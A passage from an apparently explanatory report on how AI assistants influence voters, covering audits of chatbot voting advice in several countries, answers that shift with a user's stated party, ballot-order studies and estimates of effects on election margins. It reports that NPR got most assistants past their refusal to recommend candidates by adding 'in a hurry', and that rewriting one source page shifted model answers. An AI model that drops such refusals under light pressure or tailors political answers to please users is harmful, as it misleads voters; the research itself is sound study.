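A selective answer is harder to judge because it does teach people something. If the library user reads the version without the closures, she learns about Tarrant's bus plan and may choose Tarrant because of it. She would do better on a quiz about the candidates, but she might have chosen Wicks if she had read the balanced answer. So gains in knowledge are not enough to show that an answer was fair. A better test would be to show people the missing facts afterwards and see whether they change their minds again.

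The direction of a shift cannot settle the question either. In the British experiment, researching the topics moved people's own views in a progressive direction, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Accurate information may have favoured progressive views on those topics, or both sources may have leaned the same way.

The most direct sign of useful learning in these experiments is that people's policy preferences and chosen candidates matched more closely with the voter guide. This measure does not depend on which party gained. But the match could also improve if people chose a candidate first and then adjusted their policy preferences to fit.

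In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed a different standard for judging a chatbot's influence, the deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their opinions again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if people change their minds in similar ways after talking to a chatbot, that is some reason to think the chatbot's influence was legitimate. People who disagree about which way opinion ought to move could still accept this standard.

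In one experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. The 65 proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, and covered taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after the policy conversations as it had in the polls (p = 0.02 for the political proposals and 0.01 for those about chatbots). There was no such pattern after the travel conversations. The six models did not differ reliably in how they changed people's views.

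The deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the chatbot conversations did not. Opinions became slightly more spread out after people talked to a chatbot, though the difference from the travel group could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with their users more readily than political opponents would, but they did not test this.

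Matching the polls also does not prove that people changed their minds for the same reasons. The standard depends on the experts who chose the briefing material, and a chatbot with newer or better information could inform people well yet produce different results from an old poll. The standard has been tried only on policy proposals. An old deliberative poll cannot be used to determine what voters should learn about the candidates in a new election.

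## Audits of what public AI assistants tell voters

The experiments described so far show how a slanted answer can affect readers, but not how often voters get one. Researchers try to find out through audits, in which they ask real systems planned questions and measure the answers.

When auditors in several countries asked assistants which party to vote for, the assistants named some parties far too often and others hardly at all. American audits have found assistants leaving candidates off lists and making recommendations soon after refusing to. Auditors have rarely measured subtler kinds of slant, such as how much space each candidate gets, and none appears to have published a count of which candidate comes first.

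### Gemini's advice to German voters

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommend one party for each of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German federal election. Gemini received their answers to a post-election survey about taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth. On each issue, respondents had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 and rated its importance to them from 1 to 5.

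Atkinson and Saproza compared its advice with a simple rule, similar to those behind voting advice applications. The rule scores a voter's agreement with party *j* as

Agreement with *j* = −Σ *wᵢ* · |*xᵢ* − *zᵢⱼ*|

Here *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *zᵢⱼ* is the party's position on it, and *wᵢ* is the issue's importance to the voter. The party positions come from a 2024 survey of political experts. A score of zero means perfect agreement, and the rule recommends the party whose score is closest to zero.

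Suppose a voter places herself at 4 on taxes, 9 on immigration and 6 on climate, with importance ratings of 2, 5 and 3. A party at 6, 8 and 7 scores −(2×2 + 5×1 + 3×1) = −12. A party at 4, 5 and 6 scores −(5×4) = −20. The second party agrees with her exactly on taxes and climate, but the rule recommends the first because it is much closer on immigration, which matters most to her.

Gemini named the same party as the rule for just under 70% of people. For just over half, the party it named was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had voted for. It named the party they had voted for in about a third of cases, and one further from their views in about 12%. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer on an issue of the highest importance. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most.

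These gains are easy to overrate, because a method that uses only three issues will tend to find parties that are closer on those three. People also vote on pensions, foreign policy, or whether they trust a party to govern. The comparison with the rule is more informative, because both were based on the same three issues.

Gemini recommended the far-right AfD more often than the rule did, to 29% of people compared with roughly 19%. Just under 15% had voted for the party. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% under the rule, and rarely named the BSW, another small party. Most of the differences were between parties on the same side of politics. The additional AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the rule would have sent to the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, while most of the recommendations Die Linke lost went to the centre-left SPD.

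Atkinson and Saproza could not establish the cause. The AfD may appear more often in the model's training data, or Gemini may place the CDU/CSU closer to the centre on immigration than the experts do. Gemini's advice may also reflect a different theory of voting. Some political scientists think voters prefer a party that takes a strong stand on their side of an issue to the party closest to their own position, and advice based on that theory would favour more extreme parties. The rule is therefore a useful benchmark, but departing from it does not prove political bias.

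The skew was not due to chance, because each party's share of the recommendations was practically the same when the researchers repeated the whole exercise. But 15% of people got a recommendation for a different party the second time.

The study also tested only one model, and it submitted voters' data as rows of numbers, with twenty voters in each file. Someone who describes their views in a sentence or two might get different advice. The paper is unclear about whether the files included the party each person had voted for. If they did, Gemini could have copied some of its answers, but that would have lowered the AfD's share towards 15%, so copying cannot explain the surplus.

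### Favoured parties in other countries

The Dutch data protection authority found a more extreme pattern in October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, when it compared several chatbots with two established voting advice applications. According to de León, Votta and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Four other parties barely appeared, and another four were practically invisible, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

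This is strong evidence of omission because the voter agreed with the party on everything. A party might otherwise reasonably appear less often because few voters share its views.

A sizeable minority of voters may be exposed to such advice. De León and colleagues report that in a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens before the election, 10% of respondents, and 17% of those under 35, said they were likely to ask an AI tool about candidates, parties or election issues. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that nearly 5% of voters in Britain had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026.

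In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models with web search during the campaign for Japan's February 2026 lower house election. When a profile expressed left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party.

The researchers attribute this largely to the sources the models could reach, according to Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC). In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) found a citation pattern in four of the models that fits this explanation. Between 25% and 44% of the citations led to sites in a category that includes parties' and candidates' own pages, 46% to 61% to the press, and only 1% to 3% to independent institutions such as government agencies. A party that publishes a lot of openly accessible material could therefore have an advantage,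 although citation counts cannot show that those pages caused the advice.

Researchers in Denmark also found that all of the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). In Germany, chatbots steered left-wing voters away from the most left-wing party, while in Japan they steered them towards it. A test in one country is therefore a poor guide to which parties an assistant will favour in another, and chatbots do not always put small parties at a disadvantage.

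### Answers that change with the user's politics

In the Japanese study, changing a profile's position on an issue changed how often a model recommended a party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing its gender or region changed it by only 0.5 to 7 points. This is mostly how voting advice should work, because wanting higher defence spending, for example, is a relevant reason to prefer some parties to others. The problem was that the models directed profiles with left-leaning views to a single party.

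A change in the balance of an answer is harder to justify when it happens merely because the user names a party. Zhang and Xiao tested for this with 109 questions about the 2024 US presidential candidates, such as which one voters believed would handle the economy best. They gave three models web pages from the time and a short description of the user. They then divided the words of each sentence equally among the parties it mentioned and calculated the Democrats' share.

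| Description of the user | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 50.1% | 56.0% |
| Democrat | 61.1% | 54.3% | 57.8% |
| Independent | 56.8% | 53.3% | 56.9% |
| Republican | 49.5% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

All three models gave the Democrats more space when the user was a Democrat than when the user was a Republican. The gap was 11.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and about 3 for the two newer models. Describing a voter's interests and religiosity without naming a party had less effect on GPT-4o mini.

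In these shares, an answer that named no party counted as zero for both, so part of the difference between the columns may come from refusals, which were more common with GPT-5 mini. For the same reason, equal treatment would produce a figure somewhat below 50%. Criticism and praise also count alike, so a Democrat who reads more about Kamala Harris may be reading about her faults.

The models were small and could not search the live web, so the numbers may not apply to current assistants. Still, the direction of the results matches what Cen and colleagues found during the 2024 campaign. The models they tested were most sensitive to a user's stated identity in questions about the candidates, campaign events and the election's significance.

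In 2026, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has been studying how AI assistants' answers vary between users. Its members told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

### Refusals that give way

Whether an assistant recommends candidates can also depend on the user, as NPR's test before the November midterms, part of McQue's report, shows. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about five New York races, posing in turn as a liberal concerned about abortion rights, an independent concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative opposed to gun regulation.

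All five assistants declined to recommend candidates at first. NPR got around most of the refusals by adding that the user was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, every assistant except Gemini gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider. None gave the independent a list, though the independent was the closest of the three to an undecided voter.

Undecided voters may still receive such advice. There was only one independent, and she raised a concern that candidates of every party claim to share. An undecided voter with a strong view on abortion might well have received a list.

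OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that Claude's two lists had followed the criteria in the prompts. It added that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. That sample ended more than a month before election day, and the figure is a share of all conversations, so it does not measure what proportion of Claude's users asked for voting advice at least once.

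Gemini's behaviour varied with the setting. It refused requests from all three of NPR's invented voters, but named a party for every German in Atkinson and Saproza's data. An older audit, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), found that Gemini answered only 2% of prompts about elections, while ChatGPT answered most. The German results show the advice Gemini gave when it complied, but a voter using the ordinary Gemini app might have received none.

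### Errors and missing candidates

Audits of AI answers to practical questions, such as how to register, have found very different error rates. States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI twice. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a verifiable error. In early 2026, it found no errors in 402 answers about three states.

Another study, still in progress, had worse results. The consultancy Dewey Square Group is testing seven AI products on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2026, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic responded that some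 of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers worked partly through its API, which is meant for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar.

Forum AI found even worse results, with at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

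The choice of products explains some of these differences. Claude and Copilot, which States United did not test, produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the Dewey Square study. But ChatGPT was in both studies, so the questions or the marking must also have differed, unless ChatGPT became less accurate between February and October. Because an error rate depends on the questions as much as on the assistant, a single figure for "chatbot accuracy" is not very informative.

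States United also found that answers naming only real candidates often left others out.

| Question: who is running for… | Incomplete lists, ChatGPT | Incomplete lists, Google AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

The samples were small. The percentages for governor are consistent with 16 of ChatGPT's 18 candidate lists being incomplete, and 4 of Google's 9. Arizona caused much of the problem because it had at least nine declared candidates for governor and more could still enter. The assistants relied heavily on Wikipedia for these answers and almost never linked to the state's official election website.

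States United's count of incomplete candidate lists is the most direct American evidence of omission, since a voter cannot consider a candidate whose name never appears. Lesser-known candidates were probably left out most often, but States United did not identify who was missing, so the published figures cannot confirm this.

During the study, around 2 February 2026, Google began answering many election questions with links alone, while spot checks on other subjects still produced written summaries. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. Dropping the summary removes any slant in its wording, but it also returns the voter to a ranked list.

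When the Dewey Square researchers asked chatbots about criticisms that opponents had made of a candidate, the answers generally drew on less trustworthy sources. Even if each statement in an answer were true, the unfavourable material might come from sites with a reason to select it.

### One-sided answers about issues and candidates

In June 2026 The Washington Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder report these results:

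| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | one answer | the rest |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab markets its model to conservatives, but a company's stated politics do not reliably predict its model's answers. OpenAI's model endorsed raising taxes on the wealthy and choosing the president by popular vote, according to an article carried by Jewish World Review.

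AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* notes that the test allowed only 30 words per answer and used the API with no personalisation. Thirty words leave little room for a second side, so the same models might well have included one in a longer answer. Gemini's answers show that a short answer can cover both sides, but the percentages are better for ranking models under a tight word limit than for estimating how many of their ordinary answers are one-sided. The questions also concerned policies, not candidates. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models that leaned one way in a survey often did not lean that way in conversation.

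Ordinary readers perceive a similar lean. Political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth gave 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The ratings measure perceived slant, which matters for trust, but an accurate answer can also seem slanted to someone who dislikes its content.

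The largest body of evidence on AI answers about candidates comes from the 2024 US presidential campaign, when Cen and colleagues collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025). Some questions asked models to compare candidates on particular traits. The models most often associated Donald Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and frequently linked Kamala Harris to "compassionate" and "honorable". GPT models refused to answer these questions most often, and Gemini models least often.

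The word "weak" was an exception. The models rated all the candidates similarly on it, despite heavy news coverage of Joe Biden's age and health. Cen and colleagues suspect that developers had added a specific safeguard. If so, a safeguard meant to make answers more neutral may also have hidden a concern many voters considered relevant.

These are forced comparisons, and few voters ask an assistant which candidate is more "temperamental". The associations could still influence which facts a model selects when someone asks a general question, but the study did not test that.

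### Who comes first and who gets more space

No published audit appears to have measured which candidate assistants name first in ordinary answers about an election. Zhang and Xiao counted whether a party appeared and how many words it got, but not its position. Cen and colleagues have publicly released the answers they collected, which provide much of the material needed for such an audit. A researcher could count how often Harris came before Trump in answers to questions that name neither candidate.

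A few studies have measured how much space AI answers give each side. In the audit by Potter and colleagues, described earlier, answer length favoured Biden over Trump. In Zhang and Xiao's test, the Democrats had the larger word count in about 59% of answers, with ties split evenly. Neither study shows how current assistants handle races for mayor or school board, and the imbalance in Zhang and Xiao's test may reflect the web pages the models were given.

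Zhang and Xiao used the same test to measure parties missing from answers. They divided the 11 parties in the Japanese election into three groups by their final vote. For each question, they picked one party from each group, choosing only parties that at least one of the supplied web pages mentioned.

| Parties by final vote | Answers that named the party | Share of words about parties |
|---|---|---|
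| Top four | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| Middle four | 72.4% | 10.1% |
| Bottom three | 28.6% | 3.7% |

The smallest parties were missing from more than 70% of answers even though they appeared in the source material. Some of these omissions are reasonable. A voter who asks which party supports a policy does not need to hear about all 11, and a party that opposes it may not belong in the answer. The Dutch test is stronger evidence of unfair omission because it included voters who agreed completely with the missing parties.

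Any judgement that a party gets too little attention also depends on what its fair share would be. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) put neutral questions to ChatGPT and Copilot in the languages of five countries before the 2024 European Parliament elections. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. The researchers compared its mentions with earlier election results, opinion polls and news coverage, and found some overrepresentation of far-right and Green parties, although the language models were more balanced than the search engines. The evidence is thin because the two assistants gave only 128 answers across all five countries. Some of the mentions may also have been hostile.

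A benchmark of equal space favours tiny parties, one based on past results favours established parties, and one based on news coverage favours parties that already attract attention. Equal treatment is the natural starting point in a race between two candidates, such as Tarrant and Wicks, but it is not much use when 61 candidates are running for governor.

No published audit appears to have tested whether assistants favour candidates who are prominent locally. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that vocal candidates probably benefit, but this was an expert's judgement. A test would need to compare candidates' local press coverage with the space and treatment assistants give them.

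Indirect evidence suggests that what campaigns publish can change assistants' answers. Zhang and Xiao rewrote one of the web pages supplied to a model so that it favoured a chosen party, and left the others unchanged. Reorganising the page raised the share of answers that named one of the smallest Japanese parties by about 4 percentage points, from a base of 29%. Stressing what set a party apart from its rivals typically raised the Democrats' share of words by one or two points. These gains are modest, but they came from changing a single page, and a well-funded campaign could publish dozens. However, the test assumed that the assistant would find the rewritten page, which is a large part of the difficulty in practice.

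### Models are also swayed by the order of what they read

An assistant that searches the web reads its sources in some order before it writes. If that order affects its judgement, its answer could be slanted.

Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, tested models on a classic psychology experiment about first impressions. He described two job candidates with the same six adjectives, three good and three bad, listing the good traits first for one candidate and the bad traits first for the other. In the first version, a model saw both candidates and chose which to interview. In the second, it rated each separately from 1 to 5. He used 200 pairs, and the table shows how often each description won.

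| Model | Choosing: good traits first | Choosing: bad traits first | Rating: good traits first | Rating: bad traits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31% | 9.5% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | refused | refused | 5% | 17.5% |

In the remaining cases the model showed no preference or, occasionally, refused. The direction of the order effect depended on how Hämäläinen put the question. GPT-4o favoured the candidate whose good traits came first when it chose between two, but when it rated them separately it more often favoured the one whose good traits came last, as did the other two models. Claude's refusals were the most sensible response, because it pointed out that the two candidates had identical characteristics.

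Hämäläinen ran these tests in January 2025, and current models may behave differently. Bare lists of adjectives give a model little other information to use, so order probably matters more than it would among detailed articles. Zhang and Xiao shuffled the order of their web pages between runs to average out its influence, not to measure it.

A direct test would give an assistant the same pages about Tarrant and Wicks in different orders and compare its answers. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the order of an assistant's sources changes what it tells voters about real candidates.

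## Ballot order studies and the possible effect on an election result

No experiment has measured how slanted AI answers affect official election results. Ballot studies can measure how the order of candidates' names affects those results, because some places choose the order by lottery.

Coming first on a ballot makes little or no difference to major-party candidates in general elections, but it adds about two to three percentage points to a candidate's vote share where party labels don't help voters choose. Whether an effect of that size changes a result depends on how many undecided voters it reaches. At the levels of AI use reported in 2026, a slanted AI assistant could probably change the result of only a very close election, and only if most of its answers favored the same side.

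### How a ballot lottery works

Until 1975, incumbents came first on the ballot in most of California's statewide races. The state's Supreme Court struck down that rule, and the legislature replaced it with a lottery. Officials draw the 26 letters at random, and ballots list candidates by surname, using the drawn order as the alphabet.

For statewide offices, that order applies only in the first of 80 districts. In each district after that, the top name moves to the bottom. If the first district's ballot lists Adams, Brown, Clark, the second lists Brown, Clark, Adams. Researchers can compare Adams's share of the vote where she is listed first with her share elsewhere. This is a *natural experiment*, in which chance assigns the positions much as a researcher would.

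*Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) applied this comparison to 473 candidates in 80 California races between 1978 and 2002. The table shows the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points. In party primaries, the gain is a share of that party's vote.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
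| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Six smaller parties | 0.16 to 0.56 | 0.40 to 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The general-election estimates for the two major parties have margins of error of about one point, so a small effect is still possible. Even a gain of 0.3 points is substantial for a minor candidate with 1% of the vote.

Each election has only one draw and the districts run from north to south, so a candidate's ballot position can coincide with regional differences in party support. An earlier study had found that George W. Bush did more than nine points better in California in 2000 where he was listed first than where he was listed last. Ho and Imai showed that the districts where he was listed first also had more registered Republicans. He did about one point better in first place than across all his other positions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pooling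 many races and draws reduces the problem of such coincidences.

### Local elections and missing party labels

City council and school board elections use the same lottery without the rotation, so every voter in a contest sees the same order. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) examined 7,846 of these elections, all nonpartisan. First-listed candidates won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if order made no difference. This means they won about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise have lost.

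These figures are chances of winning, not shares of the vote. The advantage was smaller in races with fewer candidates. The first-listed candidate won 912 of 1,717 two-candidate races for a single seat (53.1%), so order seems to have changed the winner in about 3% of them.

An office's obscurity only partly explains the effect of ballot order. In the general elections that Ho and Imai studied, the prominence of the office made no clear difference to that effect when the ballot showed party labels. The one nonpartisan office in their data, the head of the state's schools, was also among the least prominent, so they couldn't separate the influence of obscurity from that of missing party labels.

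Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, provide better evidence about labels. They studied North Carolina judges' races that appeared without party labels, on the same ballot as a presidential race that had them. In six of 13 races, the two parties' candidates were listed in the opposite order from the presidential race. Some voters apparently assumed that the order was the same and chose the wrong judge. The researchers estimate that 12.0% of Democratic partisans and 15.4% of Republican partisans made this mistake.

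Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals of roughly 5% to 19% and 8% to 23%, and both are extrapolated to hypothetical precincts where everyone supports one party. But reversing the order had no detectable effect in 17 later races with party labels, which makes the explanation more convincing.

### How a ballot differs from an answer

When a lottery sets the ballot order, voters have no reason to think the first candidate is the best. A reader of an assistant's answer lacks that assurance and may take the first candidate to be the assistant's recommendation, or at least the more important of the two. Order could therefore matter more in an answer than on a ballot. The North Carolina voters show that people can read meaning into the order of names even when it has none.

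Other differences suggest that order matters less in an AI answer than on a ballot. A ballot gives little more than names, parties and occupations, while an answer about Tarrant and Wicks gives reasons to prefer one of them. Voters also see the ballot as they choose, so the effect of its order has no time to fade.

The cause of ballot order effects is uncertain. A common theory is that voters go down the list and stop at the first acceptable candidate. If so, the second name should do as well as the first in a contest with two or three seats, because voters still have a vote left after their first choice. But Meredith and Salant found that candidates listed second were about seven percentage points less likely to win than those listed first, so something else must contribute, at least if voters know how many candidates they can choose.

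The percentages also describe different groups. Ballot studies measure gains among everyone who votes, while most of the experiments described earlier measured gains among people without a settled choice. If a fifth of voters had no preference and the rest ignored the order, a two-point gain overall would be a ten-point gain among that fifth. The ballot figures therefore can't simply replace the experimental ones in a calculation about undecided voters.

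### From an effect to a margin

In their 2015 paper, Epstein and Robertson proposed a formula for this calculation. The largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn is roughly

*W* = *i* × *u* × VMP

Here *i* is the share of voters with internet access, *u* is the share of those voters who are undecided, and VMP is vote manipulation power. In the paper's example, 80% of voters have access, 10% of them are undecided and the VMP is 25%. This gives a margin of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 2% of the vote.

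Zweig rejects the formula for the same reason she rejects VMP. However, the formula works in a race between two candidates who start with equal support, because VMP then equals the average winning margin among the people reached.

It works less well with three candidates. Epstein and Robertson put the margin there at 75% to 100% of the two-candidate value. With the Indian VMP of 10.6%, that implies a change of about 8 to 10.6 points among the people reached. But the favoured candidates gained 3.6 points, which can change the margin over any one rival by at most 7.2.

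The other weakness is that *i* counts everyone with internet access, including people who never look up the candidates. For an assistant, the relevant figure is the share of undecided voters who consult it. In the Caucus AI poll, 9% of voters without a party preference expected to use a chatbot. If 10% of 1,000,000 voters are undecided and 9% of those ask an assistant, 9,000 people would consult one.

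Among these voters, a shift of four percentage points changes 360 votes and moves the margin by 720. Four points is about the gain in the Indian search experiment and close to half the gap between the opposing chatbots in Canada and Poland. A shift of 19.5 points, the gain implied by the American search experiments with unfamiliar candidates, changes 1,755 votes and moves the margin by 3,510.

The next table varies the inputs.

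| Case, with 1,000,000 voters | Undecided people reached | Change in margin, 4-point shift | Change in margin, 19.5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% undecided, 9% of them ask | 9,000 | 720 | 3,510 |
| 5% undecided, 9% ask | 4,500 | 360 | 1,755 |
| 30% undecided, 9% ask | 27,000 | 2,160 | 10,530 |
| 10% undecided, 3% ask | 3,000 | 240 | 1,170 |
| 10% undecided, 60% see an AI answer | 60,000 | 4,800 | 23,400 |
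| 30% undecided, 60% see an AI answer | 180,000 | 14,400 | 70,200 |

The 60% figure is the share of Americans who say they read the AI summaries above search results. Not all of them will see a summary about the candidates, so the last two rows are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

In the starting case, the margin moves by 0.07% of the vote with the smaller shift and 0.35% with the larger. Few elections are that close, but the 2010 Australian contest between Gillard and Abbott, which Epstein and Robertson used in their experiments, had a margin of 0.24%.

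The calculation is the same for a small town, but the inputs may be larger, because more people are undecided and fewer know the candidates. If Tarrant and Wicks have 10,000 voters, 30% of them undecided, and 9% of those ask an assistant, the slant reaches 270 people. A four-point shift among them would move the margin by about 22 votes, and a 19.5-point shift would move it by about 105.

### What could shrink the effect

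All these figures depend on the shift lasting until people vote, which the search experiments did not test. About a third of the effect remained a month after the American chatbot conversations, though that estimate is uncertain, and 60% remained after three weeks in the social media experiment by Velez and colleagues. At those rates, 720 votes would fall to about 245 or 430. The effect would have no time to fade among people who ask an AI while filling out their ballots.

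The calculation also ignores other sources of information. Wicks can knock on doors and advertise, and voters can read a newspaper or ask a different assistant. Epstein and colleagues argue that opponents have no way to counteract an algorithm that favours one candidate, but this is true only in the sense that Wicks cannot edit an assistant's answer about him. Other sources might also strengthen the slant, especially if several assistants draw on the same websites. In the Japanese audit, five models from different developers all steered left-leaning profiles to the same party.

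The figures are also too high because some of the 9,000 people will not vote, and most ordinary answers are probably less slanted than the material in the experiments. With a one-point shift, the margin in the starting case moves by only 180 votes.

### Why a shared slant matters more than random variation

The calculation also assumes that all 9,000 people receive answers slanted towards the same candidate. If a separate coin toss decided the slant of each answer, about half would help Tarrant and half Wicks. A four-point effect would then typically move the margin by about eight votes in either direction (0.08 × √9,000), rather than 720.

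Between these extremes, the effect is proportional to the difference between the two shares. If 60% of answers favour Tarrant and 40% favour Wicks, Tarrant gains a fifth of the full effect, or 144 votes. A weak slant that nearly everyone receives can therefore affect the result more than strong slants that differ from user to user.

California rotates the order of statewide candidates so that each is listed first in roughly equal numbers of districts, which cancels out most of the advantage of being first. In local races, a single draw puts the same name first for every voter. The draw is fair in that each candidate has an equal chance of being listed first, but the one who is gets the whole advantage. An AI assistant that picked its first candidate at random once and then kept to that order would have the same problem.

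Random variation can also hide a shared slant. In the German audit of Gemini, some people got a different recommendation the second time, but the surplus of recommendations for the AfD remained. Two neighbours comparing their answers might notice the inconsistency but not the slant.

Slants that cancel out can still harm individual voters. In North Carolina, reversing the party order had an average effect of almost exactly zero on each party's vote (with a standard error of two points), because the state was fairly balanced and mistakes by Democrats and Republicans offset each other. More than one partisan in ten still appears to have voted for the wrong judge. In precincts that strongly favoured one party, the mistakes did not cancel out, and that party's candidate lost votes. An assistant that pushed every user towards a poorly matched candidate could likewise leave the result unchanged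 while serving its users badly.

### Do rankings already decide elections?

Epstein believes search rankings already decide many elections. In a 2018 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, he wrote that Google had probably been determining "upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections for several years. In 2024, he told a Texas Senate committee that Google had flipped hundreds of elections, including the 2020 presidential election, and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in that year's presidential race.

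Epstein argues that any slant in Google's rankings would reach many people, since Google handles about 90% of searches in most countries. Few people notice a slant, and they may see it many times during a campaign. An algorithm that responds to popularity could also favour one candidate without anyone intending it. For direct evidence, Epstein's team saved the results of 13,207 election-related searches before the 2016 US election. He says that Google's results favoured Hillary Clinton in all ten positions on the first page.

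The 25% figure closely matches a statistic in the 2015 paper that nearly a quarter of national elections have margins under 3%. But that paper claimed only that rankings "could conceivably" affect a substantial number of elections. A narrow margin does not show that rankings changed the result. They changed it only if they favoured the winner and the winner would have lost without them.

Meredith and Salant describe a study of 595 Australian contests. In 40 of them, the estimated advantage of being listed first was larger than the winning margin. The first-listed candidate won only five of those 40, and candidates listed lower won the other 35.

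The vote totals in Epstein's testimony also require very large effects. If the totals count people who change sides, a four-point shift would produce 6.4 million switches only if 160 million undecided people saw slanted results, which is about as many people as vote in a US presidential election. Three rounds of searching produced an 11-point gain among undecided voters in the Clinton and Trump experiment. Even with a gain that large, 58 million undecided people would have to see slanted results.

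An earlier estimate has a similar problem. Epstein (2016) calculated in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* that biased rankings could have shifted between 239,000 and 956,000 votes towards leaving the European Union in Britain's 2016 referendum. The resulting margins ranged from 1.6% to 6.6%, and he noted that the midpoint, 4.1%, was close to the actual 3.8%. But many results would have fallen within that range. He also assumed that search results favoured leaving, inferring this from people's greater interest in the subject.

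Zweig considers an effect as small as the Indian one important in close American elections, but less worrying in European countries with many parties.

Robertson, Epstein's co-author on the 2015 paper, later worked with Green and other colleagues on *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022). Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their search results during the 2018 and 2020 US election campaigns. The researchers scored news sites from −1, for those that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for those that only Republicans shared. The average scores of the results Google showed to strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed by 0.06 in 2018 and 0.04 in 2020. The average scores of all the news the two groups visited online differed by 0.21 and 0.13.

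Google therefore showed the two groups fairly similar sources, and the groups differed more in the sources they chose themselves. This is evidence against one part of Epstein and Robertson's argument, that a search engine might show slanted rankings only to the voters most likely to be swayed. It does not test whether everyone's results favoured the same candidate, which is the slant that would matter most. The scores are also based on who shares a site, not on what is written there about a candidate.

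Epstein's evidence makes it plausible that a strong, shared slant could decide a very close race, but it does not support the idea that rankings have decided hundreds of races. Ballot researchers can estimate how often the order of names changes the winner because a lottery varied the order and officials counted the votes. Nobody has published a comparable study linking randomly varied search results or AI answers to official election returns.

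## What developers' policies and the law now require

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules against one-sided political answers, and OpenAI's rule mentions emphasis and omission by name. Neither company has a published rule about which candidate an answer names first, and neither now states clearly whether its assistant may recommend one. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published much less.

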